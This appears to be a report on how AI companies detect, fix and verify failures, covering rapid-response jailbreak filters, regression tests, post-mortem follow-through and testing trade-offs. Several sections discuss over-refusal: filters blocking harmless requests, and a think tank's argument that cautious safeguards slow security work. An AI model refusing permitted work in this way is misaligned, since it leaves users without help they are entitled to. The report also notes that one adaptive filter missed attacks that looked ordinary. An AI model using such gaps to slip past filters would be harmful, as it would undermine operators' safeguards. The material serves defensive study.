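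A rapid-response defence learns to block a new jailbreak from a few examples. *Rapid Response* (Peng, Michael and colleagues, 2024) tested this on six kinds of jailbreak and three language models. In the best method, a language model wrote many variations on each example, and the researchers trained a filter on these variations and on harmless requests. With one example of each kind, the filter cut the success rate of similar attacks more than 240-fold and of modified attacks more than 15-fold. After this training, it refused slightly more harmless requests. The 15-fold figure is the more useful guide because attackers usually change their methods once a filter blocks them.

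*AdaptiveGuard* (2025) tested a filter that updates itself when it meets unusual requests. The filter reached its best performance against a new wave of attacks after a median of two update steps, and learning new attacks barely affected how well it handled familiar requests. But when Ming and colleagues tried it on six later threats, it never adapted to two of them, because the requests in those two looked ordinary and didn't trigger an update.

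Sangfor provides the best evidence from a product in use. Between April and June 2026, its guardrail had to be updated for 15 new threats, and an automated system handled 14. Staff took over the other, which involved a less widely used language, after the system failed twice. The six automated updates that Ming and colleagues describe in detail each took 16 to 24 hours, including about two hours of staff time. The manual process took 40 to 90 hours.

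Some of the researchers work for Sangfor, which has an interest in good results, but the guardrail also did well against attacks they reproduced from other teams' work. One update cut the share of harmless requests that the guardrail wrongly blocked in a test from 67% to less than 2%, so the updates did not simply make it refuse more.

These times begin when staff examine a suspected threat. If nobody noticed a threat for a month, even a one-day update would leave users exposed for a month and a day. Chang, Chu and colleagues (2026) found in *GuardrailAgent* that updates from outside sources and feedback from within their system each improved detection, so a company should learn from outside sources as well as from attacks on its own service. Anthropic's 2025 safeguards plan combines rapid response with offline monitoring, a bug bounty and threat intelligence, all of which could supply the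 first examples.

### Checking that a fix lasts

After a fix, a company can add the failure to the tests that every later version must pass. Sangfor trains each new version of its guardrail on all the threats it has learned so far. It releases a version only if that version scores at least 95 out of 100 on the new threat and has lost no more than 5 points on any earlier one. The score on the first of the six threats fell only from 96.7, when the guardrail learned it, to 96.2 five versions later, although the rule could let small drops add up over several releases.

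A test that repeats only the original failure is too narrow. In Wu's study, every recurrence followed a fix that addressed only a single instance. Lunney and colleagues also warn against monitoring for one very specific signal, because failures often recur in a different form. They recommend reviewing past incidents that "rhyme" with the latest one.

The company should also keep counting instances after the fix. If a failure used to appear three times a week on average, a week without one would still happen about 5% of the time even if the fix did nothing. As a rough rule, a company should wait three times the usual gap between instances before concluding that the fix worked, so a failure that used to appear monthly would need three months without an instance.

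### Whether post-mortem actions get done

Companies often promise such practices in a post-mortem, but they help only once someone carries them out. *Learning From Lessons Learned* (2024) found that only 29 of 50 lessons in a set of incident reports had an action attached, although the organisations may have recorded more actions elsewhere. Lunney and colleagues, drawing on thousands of Google's post-mortems, call lack of follow-up the most common shortcoming.

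The most detailed evidence is about ordinary software and comes from Wikimedia, the organisation behind Wikipedia. *Characterizing Post-Incident Software Evolution* (Pope and Sillito, 2026) followed 810 tasks linked to incident reports from 2015 to 2024. Engineers had completed 72.6% of them, compared with 61.6% of a random sample of other tasks, but the work took longer.

| | Tasks after an incident | Other tasks |
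|---|---|---|
| Completed | 72.6% | 61.6% |
| Median time to close | 68 days | 29 days |
| Slowest quarter took at least | 447 days | 133 days |

These times leave out tasks that were still open, so they understate the delay. Another 30% of the proposed actions had no link to a task or a code change, and outsiders therefore can't tell whether anyone did them. Proposed code changes usually waited less than a day for a decision, so code review explains little of the 68 days. Engineers often had to investigate further before they knew what to change. They also forgot some tasks, sometimes because it was unclear who owned them.

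A task's priority had no clear relationship with how long it stayed open, although the few emergencies took a median of only 12 hours. Engineers completed 88% of high-priority tasks and 43% of low-priority ones, but they may have downgraded some tasks because they did not expect to do them. At Google, engineers closed high-priority actions faster on average, but the ones still open were almost as old as open low-priority ones. A high priority may lose most of its benefit if engineers neglect the action early on. Lunney and colleagues therefore recommend following up overdue actions, having senior managers review them, and closing those that nobody will have time for.

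One Google case suggests that following through on fixes is worth the effort. According to Google's *Postmortem Culture*, engineers spent several weeks adding checks after an automated process took servers out of service. A similar incident happened three years later, but the checks greatly reduced how far and how fast it spread. A company that tracked recurrences for only a year would have missed the second incident and recorded the fix as a complete success.

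### What faster correction costs

A sensitive monitor produces false alarms. Suppose software checks 6,000 conversations a day, six of which contain a fault. If it catches half of the faulty ones and wrongly flags 1% of the rest, reviewers will get three correct alarms and about 60 false ones. A reviewer who has just dismissed 20 alarms in a row may not look carefully at the next one.

Anthropic had a similar problem with the simulated tasks it uses to train its models. By spring 2026, its monitors were flagging flawed tasks faster than staff could deal with them. Reviewers dismissed some correct flags as false alarms, and those tasks stayed in use longer than they should have. Anthropic does not say why, but fatigue is a likely explanation. In April, it froze changes to the tasks for about a month, flagged more than 10% of them, and reinstated the flagged tasks only after someone had fixed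 them. It is now tightening the criteria for dismissing a flag.

Blocking jailbreaks usually means refusing some harmless requests too. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) tested an earlier set of Anthropic's filters on 5,000 real conversations. The filters refused an additional 0.38% of them, or about 19, and needed 23.7% more computing. By January 2026, Cunningham and colleagues had a system that flagged only 0.05% of real traffic and added much less computing. In a million conversations, that is 500 flagged, compared with 3,800 extra refusals from the earlier filters, and some of those 500 would be genuine attacks. They measured this by running the filters on live traffic without letting them block anything, which lets a company count false alarms before they affect users.

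Better filters have not ended the problem. CNAS (2026), a US think tank, argues that defenders often overcorrect when facing powerful attacks, and cites the deliberately cautious safeguards on Anthropic's Fable 5 as an example. SecurityBrief UK lists patching software and responding to security incidents among the harmless uses, so a cautious filter may slow people fixing other companies' faults. Anthropic says it may adjust the filters as it learns how they work in practice.

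A fix can also cause a new problem. The changes behind the Claude Code complaints were meant to address slow or wordy answers. One of them had passed weeks of testing, so haste alone does not explain why they failed.

### How much testing is worth waiting for

Another day of testing a fix is worthwhile if it is expected to prevent more harm than the original fault will do that day. Suppose the fault does $100,000 of harm a day, and an untested fix has a 20% chance of containing a new fault that would do $2 million of harm. If the first day of testing has a 50% chance of catching the new fault, it prevents $200,000 of harm on average, twice what the original fault does in that time. If each further day catches half of what remains, the second day prevents $100,000 and only breaks even. The company should therefore release the fix after one or two days of testing.

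An interim restriction changes how long a company should test a repair. If the restriction prevents 90% of the harm, waiting costs only $10,000 a day, and testing remains worthwhile for five days. If it also costs users $30,000 a day in lost service, testing is worthwhile for about three days. A company that can restrict a system quickly can therefore take more care in repairing it.

Easy rollback shortens the delay, because a bad fix does less damage if the company can undo it within hours. A change to a chatbot's instructions may therefore need little testing, but a fix that deletes users' data needs much more, even when the original fault is causing harm every day.

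### One failure with and without these practices

In this invented example, a chatbot holds a million conversations a day, and 20,000 of them are about a missed dose of medicine. On day 0 a new release makes it tell 1,000 of these users a day to take a double dose. The company can't restore the previous version because it had a serious security flaw. All the figures are assumptions:

- One affected user in 500 complains, which produces two complaints a day.
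- Staff recognise the pattern once they have ten examples together.
- Engineers need 10 days to write a fix and 7 to test it.
- Their first version misses a tenth of the wrong answers unless they spend another 5 days on wider tests.
- Without the practices, complaints wait 36 days in a queue.
- With them, software also checks 6,000 sampled conversations a day and catches half of the wrong answers, or three a day.

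| Stage | Without the practices | With the practices |
|---|---|---|
| Recognising the pattern | 41 days: 5 to collect ten complaints, 36 in the queue | 3 days: 2 to collect ten examples, 1 for a person to confirm them |
| Diagnosis | 14 days: the report passes between teams | 5 days: a named owner investigates |
| Decision | 14 days: the fix waits for the next release meeting | 1 day: a safety body orders it |
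| Writing and testing the fix | 17 days | 22 days, including wider tests |
| First fix in place | Day 86 | Day 31 |
| Correcting what the first fix missed | 131 more days, to day 217 | Not needed |
| Verification | None | 6 days, to day 37 |

The second correction takes longer than the first because the remaining fault affects only 100 people a day. That produces one complaint every five days, so it takes 50 days to collect ten. Those complaints then go through the same queue and meetings. The queue is the most arbitrary assumption, but even without it the full fix would not arrive until day 145.

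With these practices, six days without finding another wrong answer are enough to verify the fix. If the fix had missed a tenth of the wrong answers, complaints and sampling would together reveal one every two days on average, so the chance of finding none in six days would be about 5%.

The company that uses the practices also restricts the chatbot from day 4, sending 90% of missed-dose questions to a pharmacist. Its users receive 6,700 wrong answers, compared with 99,100 without the practices. The restriction accounts for 24,300 of the difference. Most of the rest comes from noticing the pattern and deciding sooner, because writing and testing the fix takes five days longer than it does without the practices.

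The restriction also withholds about 462,000 correct answers over 27 days, or 19 for every wrong answer it prevents. It is worthwhile only if a wrong answer does more than 19 times as much harm, on average, as having to ask a pharmacist. That is probably true for a heart drug but not for a vitamin, so the company should apply the restriction only to medicines that are dangerous at a double dose.
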